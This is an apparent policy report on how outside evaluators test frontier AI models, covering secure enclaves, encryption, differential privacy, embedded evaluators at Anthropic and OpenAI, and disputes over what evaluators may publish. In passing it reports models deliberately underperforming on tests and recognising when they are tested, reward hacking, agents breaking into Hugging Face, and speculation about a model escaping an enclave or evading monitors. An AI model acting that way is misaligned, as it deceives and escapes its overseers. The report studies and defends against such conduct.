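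Common standards would reduce the work needed for each new test. In March 2026, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluating AI while the model, the data or the test stays confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) says the research will inform voluntary standards and best practices. The announcement does not name any developer that has agreed to take part.

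### Doing without the enclave

Anyone who uses an enclave has to trust the company that made the chip. Some cryptographic methods avoid this, but they are much slower.

**Secure multi-party computation** splits every secret number into random-looking pieces and divides the pieces among several computers. Suppose a developer's secret is 12 and an evaluator's is 30. The developer splits 12 into 100 and −88, keeps the 100 and sends the −88. The evaluator splits 30 into −45 and 75, keeps the −45 and sends the 75. The developer adds 100 and 75 to get 175, and the evaluator adds −88 and −45 to get −133. Those totals are pieces of the sum, 42, and the computers can keep calculating with them without combining them until the end.

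Addition is easy, as the example shows, but multiplication requires the computers to exchange messages, and a language model does billions of multiplications for each word. Bluemke and colleagues say this method needs less computation than homomorphic encryption but much more communication. *PUMA* (Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports taking about five minutes to produce each token (a word or part of one) from a model with seven billion parameters. At that rate, an answer of 200 tokens would take nearly 17 hours, and answering 12,000 questions one after another would take about 23 years. Newer systems are probably faster, but they would need to be thousands of times faster to approach normal speed.

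The method does help with governance. Since no single computer holds the whole secret, the parties can require several of them to consent before anyone uses it. Bluemke and colleagues suggest giving pieces of the secret to funders or to groups that protect vulnerable people.

**Homomorphic encryption** lets a computer calculate with encrypted numbers. For example, it can add an encrypted 3 and an encrypted 4 to produce an encrypted 7 without decrypting any of the numbers. An evaluator could send encrypted questions to a developer, whose model would return encrypted answers that only the evaluator could read. The weights would never leave the developer's computers.

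Bluemke and colleagues say that this takes heavy computation even for fairly simple tasks. Language models are particularly difficult. The most common schemes handle only addition and multiplication, so engineers have to approximate everything else. The random noise that protects the data also grows with each step, and the computer has to run a computationally intensive procedure from time to time to reduce it. Even then, the evaluator has no proof that the developer used the right model.

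A developer can use **zero-knowledge proofs** to show that a particular model gave a certain answer to a certain question, without revealing the model's weights. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of the weights, and anyone can later check the proof against it. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported in *zkLLM* that they could produce such a proof for a 13-billion-parameter model in under 15 minutes. This is far too slow for every customer answer, but it might be acceptable for spot checks. The proof doesn't keep the evaluator's questions secret from the developer, who normally has to see a question to answer it and create the proof.

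| Method | Hides the weights from the evaluator | Hides the questions from the developer | Proves which model ran | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | Only if it also checks a fingerprint of the weights | Requires trust in the chip manufacturer |
| Secure multi-party computation | Yes | Yes | Not without extra checks | Huge number of messages |
| Homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | No | Very heavy computation |
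| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | Yes | Slow to produce |

Of these methods, only enclaves currently look practical for routine tests of large models. Combining methods may help. For example, an evaluator could run a test in an enclave and use occasional zero-knowledge proofs to check that customers get the same model. Researchers are also considering kinds of evidence that are easier to produce. FAR.AI's *AViD Workshop 2026* describes a meeting in May where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed subjects including enclaves, zero-knowledge proofs and recomputation. In recomputation, somebody repeats part of a calculation on a trusted machine and checks that the results agree.

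### Secrets in the results

All four methods can protect secrets during the computation, but the result may still reveal them. *Google Cloud & MLCommons launch secure MedPerf tests* (Mitchell, 2026) describes MedPerf, a platform that now lets hospitals test AI models on patient records in a protected environment, without exposing the records or the model's code. Suppose a developer learns only that its model misdiagnosed 83 of a hospital's 1,000 patients. One patient then withdraws from the study, the developer runs the test again, and the number drops to 82. The developer now knows that the model misdiagnosed that patient, without having seen any records.

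Differential privacy prevents this by adding random noise to the results. A randomised procedure *M* is *ε*-differentially private if, for any two datasets *D* and *D′* that differ by one record, and for any set *S* of possible results,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ exp(*ε*) × Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*].

Adding or removing one patient can't make any result much more or less likely. A smaller *ε* gives stronger protection. For a count like the number of misdiagnoses, the hospital can add noise from a Laplace distribution (a peaked, symmetrical curve) with a scale of 1/*ε*. With an *ε* of 0.1, about half of the answers will be wrong by seven or more, so the developer can learn almost nothing from a drop from 83 to 82.

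But the developer can average out the noise by repeating the question often enough, so the hospital needs a privacy budget. The *ε* values of separate answers add up, so if the hospital sets a budget of 1 and each answer uses 0.1, it must stop after ten answers. The table shows how far the answers could raise someone's belief that a particular patient's record is in the dataset, at most, if that belief starts at 50%.

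| Answers given | Total *ε* spent | Highest possible belief |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 52% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 62% |
| 10 | 1.0 | 73% |
| 30 | 3.0 | 95% |

Bluemke and colleagues recommend the technique for statistical work such as censuses and epidemic tracking, where only the overall pattern matters. It suits some AI tests for the same reason. An evaluator checking whether a hiring tool treats two large groups differently can tolerate a little noise.

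Differential privacy works less well for rare dangers. If a model gives usable instructions for a weapon once in 1,000 attempts, that one answer is the most important result of the test, and adding noise of seven or more to the count would hide it. Differential privacy also does little to protect the model's weights, because they aren't a collection of separate records that each need protection.

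### What a sealed test leaves unproved

**The tested model may not be the one customers use.** Attestation identifies the software in the enclave but not the weights, which the developer sends in afterwards. The enclave could compute a fingerprint of the weights and include it in the result. The developer's commercial service would then have to prove that it runs a model with the same fingerprint. Bluemke and colleagues propose a public registry of models and audits for this purpose. The hardware needed for such a proof seems to be ready, since Google Cloud (2026) describes a platform it built with Apple to serve Apple's AI features using the same kind of protection. Filters and hidden instructions also affect how a model behaves, so the fingerprint would have to cover those too.

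**The developer may have tested many times.** Trask, Messing and colleagues cite Singh and colleagues, who found that one leading company tested 27 private versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking site, and then published the best result. Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this. The parties in the 2024 rehearsal shared a log of every action, and a similar log could give the public a reliable count of attempts.

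**The test may be a bad one.** Keeping it secret makes it harder to criticise. Outsiders can't see whether the questions are clear or cover the right dangers. The developer can't challenge a grade without knowing the question, and can't easily fix a fault in its model unless the evaluator reveals the question that exposed it. AILuminate's public practice questions partly solve this, because critics can examine them and developers can learn from them. That works only if the private questions are similar in difficulty and quality, which someone other than the developer should check.

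**The hardware may be faulty.** Researchers have found several kinds of weakness in earlier enclaves, though Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues say that dealing with them helped the technology mature. They also reported in 2024 that the version for AI chips was still in public beta. A leak of the secret numbers in the chips, or careless handling of the manufacturer's certificates, would undermine the signatures that everyone relies on. The manufacturer's lowest layers of code are the same for every user, so a cloud company can't alter them to spy on one evaluator. But the weights of a leading model are worth a great deal to a thief, and a developer may reasonably hesitate to entrust them to a new kind of chip.

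**A model's written answers can leak either side's secrets.** A refusal such as "I can't help you make nerve gas" reveals roughly what the evaluator asked, so the developer shouldn't see the answers if the questions are secret. The answers could also help an evaluator imitate the model. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's staff read the answers, so the enclave protected the model's weights from them but not the model's behaviour.

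A dishonest evaluator could write code that hides part of the weights in the results. A ban on network operations wouldn't stop this, because the results are supposed to leave the enclave. The simplest defence is to limit their size. A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and a score rounded to a whole percentage carries fewer than seven, while a paragraph of text can carry hundreds.

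A second model could also check the text before it leaves the enclave. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes a system in which such a model monitors the text and paraphrases it to protect sensitive inputs. In the experiments, a standard tool identified the personal details, and the paper leaves recognising them while the system runs to future work. A paraphrase could change what the evaluator most needs to know, such as whether a set of instructions would work.

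### Fixed tests and open-ended investigations

A benchmark that has 1,000 questions and produces one score suits a sealed test because both sides know beforehand what code will run and that it will output a single score. The developer reviews the code once, and the evaluator can reuse it for the next model.

An investigator, by contrast, chooses each question based on the last discovery. Suppose an evaluator notices that a model behaves more cautiously when a prompt mentions a test. She might look at its activations, then compare it with an earlier version, then retrain it to see whether the caution disappears. Each step needs new code and new approval. In the 2024 rehearsal, people took about 27 minutes to agree on one simple program. At that rate, agreeing on 20 follow-up experiments would take about nine hours, even if everyone stayed on the call and nobody objected. Each result also reveals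 a little more about the model, so the developer has more reason to object as the investigation goes on.

The two sides could save time by approving a general tool in advance. A chat window inside the enclave would let the evaluator ask whatever she liked without showing the developer her questions, a clear improvement on using the developer's ordinary service. But the more freedom a tool gives the evaluator, the more the developer has to trust her rather than the enclave. A tool that let her run any analysis of the weights and take out any result would give her most of what the enclave was meant to protect.

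Trask, Messing and colleagues speculate that enclaves could also help test highly advanced models. If a model tried to alter its own weights or escape its restrictions, they suggest, the fingerprint would no longer match and the machine would stop. But they also warn that an administrator who could log in to a badly configured enclave could change the code after the chip had signed the fingerprints. A model that found a similar weakness might do the same, and an evaluator would need continuous monitoring to notice.

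For questions about the company itself, such as why a safety committee approved a risky release, evaluators still have to talk to its staff.

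## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access like an employee's. She can follow a model through training, read records of how staff use it, and ask an engineer why nobody acted on a warning. Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit evaluators on these terms. The agreements that followed differ a great deal, and OpenAI's agreements fall well short of its promise.

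### What tests of a finished model miss

Outside evaluators have usually tested a model's final version, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss some of the most serious risks. Apollo hopes to do embedded work itself, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its reasons are good.

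Developers often use a model internally long before they release it. If the model has goals its developer didn't intend, it might start running without supervision on the company's computers or tamper with the training of its successor. A test just before release could come after the damage is done. Apollo says the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents happened much earlier in development, so a final test couldn't have caught it.

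Training can also produce faults that are hard to see in the finished model. In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards the model for good results, and the model may learn to please the grader instead of doing what users ask. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) summarises joint research with OpenAI, which found that this tendency can grow as training goes on. Meanwhile, visible misbehaviour in leading models has been falling, according to Apollo Research's *Scheming research*. An evaluator who sees only the final version may find that it behaves well without learning why. With checkpoints, copies of the model saved at successive stages of training, she can see when the behaviour changed and what the developer was rewarding at the time.

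Models can often detect when they are being tested. Apollo found that a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 deliberately did worse on some tests, and that Meta's Muse Spark recognised tests more often than any model Apollo had examined before. Records of ordinary work inside the company are better evidence of a model's behaviour, because the model is less likely to have identified that work as a test.

Finally, safety depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring software covers every use of a model and what staff do when it raises an alarm. METR's *Updates* describes two exercises from 2026 in which evaluators spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own AI agents. In both exercises, the evaluators found new weaknesses that nobody could have found by questioning the finished model, because they were in the software around it.

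METR had already tried assessing whole companies. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models and answered questions about how they used and monitored AI. But METR still depended on what the companies chose to share. An embedded evaluator can, in principle, come across something the company didn't think to mention.

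### The promises of September 2026

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier". Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI on 12 September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) links his pledge to the alarm over the Hugging Face attack and reports that he promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems. Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also called for embedding outside evaluators.

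Companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence made a weaker promise. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), they pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. A developer could keep this promise without giving anyone an employee's access. The difference mattered in November, when OpenAI presented its new programme as fulfilling the Accord. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's pledge.

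### The agreements that followed

Anthropic acted first, announcing a partnership on 18 September with the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, will lead the work. On 15 October it announced that a team from METR had started work with employee-like access. It also named SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, as an evaluator, and said it was in early talks with other organisations, including Hugging Face.

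The new arrangement with Anthropic is a big change for METR. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which assessed Anthropic's August report for METR, was based on that document alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Now six METR employees have company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

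OpenAI announced four evaluators on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides Apollo and METR, it chose Transluce, a non-profit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, a company that analyses models' inner workings. The table lists the main terms the companies and evaluators have announced.

| Developer and evaluator | Subject | Access | Staff, time and money |
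|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic and Accenture | Attempts to make models misbehave, alignment assessments, tests of safeguards | Comparable to an employee's | Anthropic pays directly; each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years |
| Anthropic and METR | Risk assessments, which METR will publish | Employee-like | Six people, with Anthropic's equipment and workspace |
| OpenAI and Apollo | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Six people for four months |
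| OpenAI and Goodfire | Monitoring and debugging of training runs | Models' internal workings, through Goodfire's own software | Findings go mainly to OpenAI's researchers |
| OpenAI and METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, then a test of its monitoring | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Two assessments planned, the second only agreed in outline |
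| OpenAI and Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one internal one, their raw reasoning, transcripts and safety documents | Six weeks from early December; no fee, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

In each case the developer chose the evaluator. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of what happens after that choice. OpenAI reviews and approves the individual staff members, and may screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or take a concern directly to that committee.

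Goodfire's findings, unlike the others', are mainly for OpenAI's own staff, who will use them to improve their models. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a press report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down.

### How close this comes to an employee's access

Transluce describes its access as "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators' scopes were very narrow, that only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read Slack, the messaging tool OpenAI's staff use. Apollo can talk freely only to employees whom OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, the team has to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive.

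That restriction matters because an employee with a concern may not want the company to know about it. Von Arx also argues that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. An evaluator can request a document only if she knows or suspects that it exists, and people often find out through a casual remark over lunch.

OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at the company, said OpenAI was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a broader assessment in early 2027 but haven't settled the details.

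Mowshowitz welcomes the programme because OpenAI started it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment. That seems right, since OpenAI chose where the evaluators could look. The narrow scopes do have some advantages. METR can set its own priorities within the training run it examines, and six people may learn more from studying one run closely than from looking around a large company.

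Anthropic's agreement with METR is much closer to what both companies promised. The Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reports in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* that METR's team can use internal tools and systems almost as freely as Anthropic's own risk assessment team. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, said that besides access, evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter.

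### The Evaluator Forum's five conditions

On the day Anthropic announced the Accenture partnership, more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations published an open letter, AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The signatories included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and staff of several evaluators, some of whom stood to gain from the access they were demanding. They set out five conditions:

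1. Evaluators should be independent, keep editorial control, and disclose and reduce conflicts of interest. A developer shouldn't own or govern them, have other significant business with them, or make payment depend on their findings.
2. Developers should admit several organisations with different expertise, and let them make their disagreements public.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms. They should also be able to speak to the company's board without a filter.
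4. Developers shouldn't retaliate against evaluators for unwelcome findings or reasonable methods. Evaluators need protection from vindictive lawsuits, and funding that they won't lose by criticising the company.
5. Evaluators should get the same access as the senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including private conversations with staff, with exceptions for customers' sensitive data.

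Accenture seems to fail the first condition. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture already has the largest deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture is big enough not to depend on Anthropic's fees, but it has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with a supplier whose product it uses so widely. Both developers have begun to meet the second condition by choosing several organisations. Transluce's right to go directly to the board committee meets part of the third. Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to meeting the fifth, but OpenAI's pilots do not.

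The signatories want developers and evaluators to turn conditions like these into enforceable standards. They give AEF-1, the Forum's standard for minimum operating conditions, as an example, and list METR, SecureBio and Transluce as early adopters. Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document its conditions at OpenAI. If other evaluators do the same, readers could compare the terms of different evaluations without working through a new contract each time. The signatories also say that embedding should add to, not replace, public transparency and wider researcher access.

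### Checking a developer's claims

An evaluator with an employee's access still has to decide what to look for. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or disprove the developer's own safety claims. Apollo will examine four such claims at OpenAI. In these claims, "subversion" means a model secretly working against its developer's efforts to align or control it.

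- Training did not reward subversion.
- Strong tests do not provoke subversion.
- Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
- Staff could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

The third claim depends on the fourth. Suppose an evaluator reads *n* randomly chosen transcripts of internal use and finds no attempt at subversion. If she would recognise a share *d* of such attempts, she can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/(*nd*) of all transcripts contain one. If she reads 3,000 transcripts and would recognise every attempt, the limit is one in 1,000. If she would recognise only one attempt in ten, the limit rises to one in 100. A company that ran a million tasks could then have had up to 10,000 attempts without contradicting her result, although finding one clear example would disprove the claim.

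An evaluator can also accept a claim but find the evidence for it inadequate. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed, but only because of other evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. It judged that the report itself didn't adequately support the conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its small sample and its wording, and had counted one missing answer as a "no".

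The method's main weakness is that the developer chooses what to claim. If nobody at the company has thought of a danger, there may be no claim about it to check. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to set their own criteria and change the scope as problems emerge. An evaluator could check the stated claims first and then spend some of her time on anything that looked odd.

### How much assurance an audit gives

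An evaluator who spent a week with a model and one who spent a year inside the company can both call their work an independent audit. Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show readers how far they can rely on an audit's result.

Brundage and colleagues describe level 1 as the peak of practice in January 2026. At this level, the auditor relies heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. Level 2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements, and a broader look at risks across the organisation. At level 3, auditors take still less for granted, and at level 4 they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They say levels 3 and 4 aren't yet technically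 or organisationally feasible.

METR's work at Anthropic could plausibly reach level 2. OpenAI's pilots are harder to place because they examine a few subjects in depth rather than the whole company. None of this work is close to level 4. A company that selects the evaluators, the models and the employees they may speak to could hide a good deal from them. There is no evidence that OpenAI is hiding information this way, but evaluators would need more freedom than these contracts allow to rule it out.

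### Who oversees the evaluator

Embedding evaluators doesn't remove the recursive oversight problem, because the public has to rely on people the developer chose, admitted and in some cases paid.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) says that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the results. The last rule is necessary, but evaluators still have an incentive to please the developer. Suppose a developer pays an evaluator $5 million a year whatever it finds. If a harsh report would cut the chance of renewal from 90% to 60%, publishing it would cost the evaluator $1.5 million in expected income.

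Refusing payment helps an evaluator stay independent of AI companies, but it still depends on them for access. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, yet it needs OpenAI's agreement to get the broader access it hopes for in 2027. METR says AI companies have given it access and tokens, which are units of model use. It is better protected than most evaluators because it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, but it couldn't do this kind of work if every developer refused it access.

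So far this dependence hasn't silenced evaluators. METR publicly criticised Anthropic's evidence in May and still gained wider access in October. Apollo tested a version of Claude Opus 4.6 before release and declined to give any formal assessment of it. These examples are encouraging, though outsiders can't know what evaluators have decided to leave out.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Accountants have faced this problem for much longer. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year, after Andersen had approved accounts that hid large debts. Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which banned auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Accenture's wider business with Anthropic raises a similar concern, although Accenture, the evaluator,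 is Anthropic's customer.

**Pooled funding.** Anthropic says that pooled or government sources should fund evaluators, and that it is paying Accenture directly because neither source exists yet. Financial auditing offers little direct evidence on pooled funding, because fees from listed companies fund the US board that oversees auditors, but each company still pays its own auditor.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their emissions. In an experiment by the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. These auditors received a fixed fee from a central fund and knew that others might recheck their readings. They were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories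 reduced their pollution. The experiment changed how auditors were chosen, paid and checked all at once, so it doesn't show that a central fund would work alone. If AI developers paid into a fund but still chose their own evaluators, the evaluators would have a reason to please them.

Several evaluators can catch each other's mistakes only if their work overlaps. Until 1987, two firms divided the audit of the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, and neither saw the whole bank. Regulators closed it in 1991 after discovering a huge fraud. OpenAI's evaluators also mostly cover separate subjects. It would be useful to give two of them the same question and records, and to publish any differences between their answers.

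Sarbanes-Oxley requires the partner in charge of an audit to change after five years, and EU rules generally require large listed companies to change audit firms after ten. A new auditor has less loyalty to the client but takes time to learn how the company works. AI evaluators currently have too little time inside companies, and a team that leaves after six weeks may have only just learned where to look. Brundage and colleagues put more weight on cooling-off periods for people who move between auditors and developers in either direction. These are probably more urgent than rotation, since auditors and developers compete for the same small group of experts.

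**Accreditation.** Brundage and colleagues also want evaluators to earn certificates for particular specialties and lose them for bad work. Their proposed "auditor of auditors" is modeled on the US audit board. In 46% of the audits it inspected in 2023, the board found that the auditor hadn't gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. The board often picks risky audits, so the overall rate was probably lower. Oversight didn't prevent these failures, but without inspections few people would have known about them.

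The accounting firm KPMG hired former members of the board's staff and obtained confidential lists of the audits that inspectors planned to examine. In 2019 KPMG agreed to pay a $50 million penalty for this and other misconduct. An accreditation body for AI would need to protect against similar leaks, and would have to recruit from an even smaller pool of experts.

### Carrying secrets to rivals

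METR is now working inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has to worry that METR's staff will pass that company's methods to the other. Anthropic was so concerned about helping competitors that it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Even an honest evaluator can have a developer's secrets stolen. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive. But an evaluator that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and it probably has a smaller security budget than any of them.

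Companies usually rely on contracts to protect confidential information. OpenAI's 2025 contract extracts include a confidentiality clause that expires after two years for most information but protects trade secrets for as long as they remain secret. Such clauses work well for documents but less well for ideas, because if an evaluator later advises another company, it may be impossible to prove where her advice came from.

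Developers can also limit what information evaluators take away. OpenAI's protocols include a secure environment on its premises, disclosure of conflicts of interest, and cooling-off periods. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. An AI system could summarise material that is too sensitive for even that group to see.

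All of these safeguards have drawbacks for the evaluator. If she works on the developer's laptop, the developer may be able to see which files she opens. She would also need some way to check that an AI summary hadn't left out the important part. Pooled funding doesn't affect secrecy, but rotating evaluators and using several of them both increase the number of people who know each secret.

Screening has a similar problem. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to check Transluce's staff for security risks, but a developer that decides who passes could reject someone known for asking awkward questions. An outside body could do the checks instead, as governments do when they grant security clearances to defence contractors' employees. The developer could still report a specific concern about a person, but it wouldn't make the final decision.

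## Who decides what evaluators may publish

An evaluator inside an AI company learns things the company doesn't want its rivals to read, and somebody has to decide which of these things she may publish. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to leave that decision to the evaluator. The best terms they have agreed to since let the company cut evidence from a report but not block its conclusions, so it matters a lot how much evidence the company cuts.

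### Why the best evidence is often secret

According to a source in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), the information that developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge a model's risk. For example, if an evaluator wants to know how soon a company's models could do most of its research, the best evidence would be how much computing power the company uses for each kind of training and how well its unreleased models perform. A rival would want the same figures because they show which methods work and how far ahead the company is. Anthropic's examples of commercially sensitive material are compute and training information.

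The overlap is smaller for other questions. For example, a transcript of a model lying to a customer can be alarming without helping a rival build models.

Where the overlap is large, the bundling problem means that cutting a secret often cuts the evidence for the finding. In a hypothetical case, an evaluator writes that a model's success rate at breaking into test networks rose from 20% to 70% after the developer tripled its training on security tasks, and that a training run twice as large will finish in March. The developer cuts the word "tripled" because rivals could learn from it what works. It cuts the size and date of the next run because they reveal its plans. Then it cuts the two percentages because a rival could use them to estimate how much the extra training achieved. Each cut is reasonable, but the evaluator is left able to publish only that the model has become better at breaking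 into networks and may improve further, which is true of almost any new model.

The evaluator could still give much of the warning by making it less precise. A rival would learn very little from "The success rate more than tripled, and we expect another large rise within six months," but a hospital's security team could act on it.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes one such compromise. Anthropic had left out of its report the evidence that Claude Opus 4 wasn't dramatically more capable than an earlier model. METR's agreement with the report depended partly on that evidence, so it recommended including a summary of it. Anthropic then disclosed that it had given METR an estimate of the increase in "effective compute" (computing power, adjusted for improvements in method). It kept the estimate secret, but readers could at least see what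 kind of evidence had helped persuade METR.

### The negotiations of October 2026

Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". On 13 October, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both privately sought significant control over publication. Its account relies on two unnamed people familiar with the talks, who said the companies were worried that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals.

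Stan (2026) writes in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that, until at least 5 October, both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish. By 8 October, according to one of the two people, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

Anthropic told Reuters that this description didn't fit all of its work with evaluators. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods and decided what to publish, but it kept the right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports. It usually removed secret details, and evaluators could tell readers when it had made large cuts.

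These replies leave much of the story unrefuted. Anthropic confirmed that it wanted approval rights over newcomers, who have the least experience arguing with it. A new firm might well misunderstand a model, but Anthropic doesn't need a veto to correct the mistake, because it could comment on a draft.

Anthropic's terms with METR became public on 15 October. Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* that Anthropic can't veto METR's publications but can require cuts in narrow categories that the two sides define in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and information about model architectures. METR can publicly criticise a cut as long as it doesn't reveal what was removed. This is a big improvement on requiring the company's approval to publish, though "information about model architectures"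 could cover a lot if Anthropic interpreted it broadly.

OpenAI's terms with Apollo, announced in November, are broader. According to Apollo's summary, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI can ask Apollo to cut any confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them.

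Reuters also described two proposals for preventing leaks. Under one, the developer's employees would watch the evaluators as they worked. An engineer who wants to admit to them that her team rushed a safety test will probably be less candid if a colleague is watching. The other proposal would stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That rule could be sensible for individuals, but if it covered whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI.

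Evaluators can reduce the risk of leaks in less restrictive ways. METR (2026) said in February that only the researchers on an evaluation can see the model's output, and that staff refer to each unreleased model by an animal codename. Each evaluation also has its own private copy of METR's code. These precautions mainly protect against accidents.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's assessment of research acceleration, published on 5 November, shows how much a developer can remove from a report without blocking it. METR wanted to know how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. If each generation of models helps build a better one, a company's abilities could grow faster than anyone's safety measures.

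Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR staff equal to about two and a half full-time people were at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used to analyse data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes the compute used in each area of training, the scores of internal models and forecasts for a future one. ("RSI" is recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI.)

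METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%.

Under the agreement for this assessment, Anthropic could cut any non-public information. That is much broader than the categories announced in October, probably because the work began two months earlier. METR says that it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic cut most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it made the cuts to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

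Part of the reason for the cuts is the public interest. If the danger is that AI development is moving too fast, publishing ways to speed it up would increase that danger. But the cuts also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and a reader can't tell which motive mattered more for any particular cut.

METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made cuts and to say whether its findings depended on the missing information. It published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Even this disclosure was difficult, because METR couldn't describe some cuts clearly without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to hide.

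### Weighing a conclusion without its evidence

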